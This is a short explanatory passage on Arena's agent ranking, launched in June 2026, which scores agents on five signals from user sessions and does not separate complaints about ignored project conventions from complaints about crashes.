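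Arena's ranking of agents, launched in June 2026, uses signals from people's sessions rather than paired votes. It began with five: whether the user marked the task a success, whether praise outnumbered complaints, whether the agent carried out corrections, how quickly it recovered from failed commands, and whether it tried to use tools that don't exist. Arena's *Product Changelog* records that users have been able to connect their own GitHub repositories since August. A complaint that an agent ignored a project's conventions would now lower its score, but so would a complaint about a crash, and the ranking doesn't separate the two.
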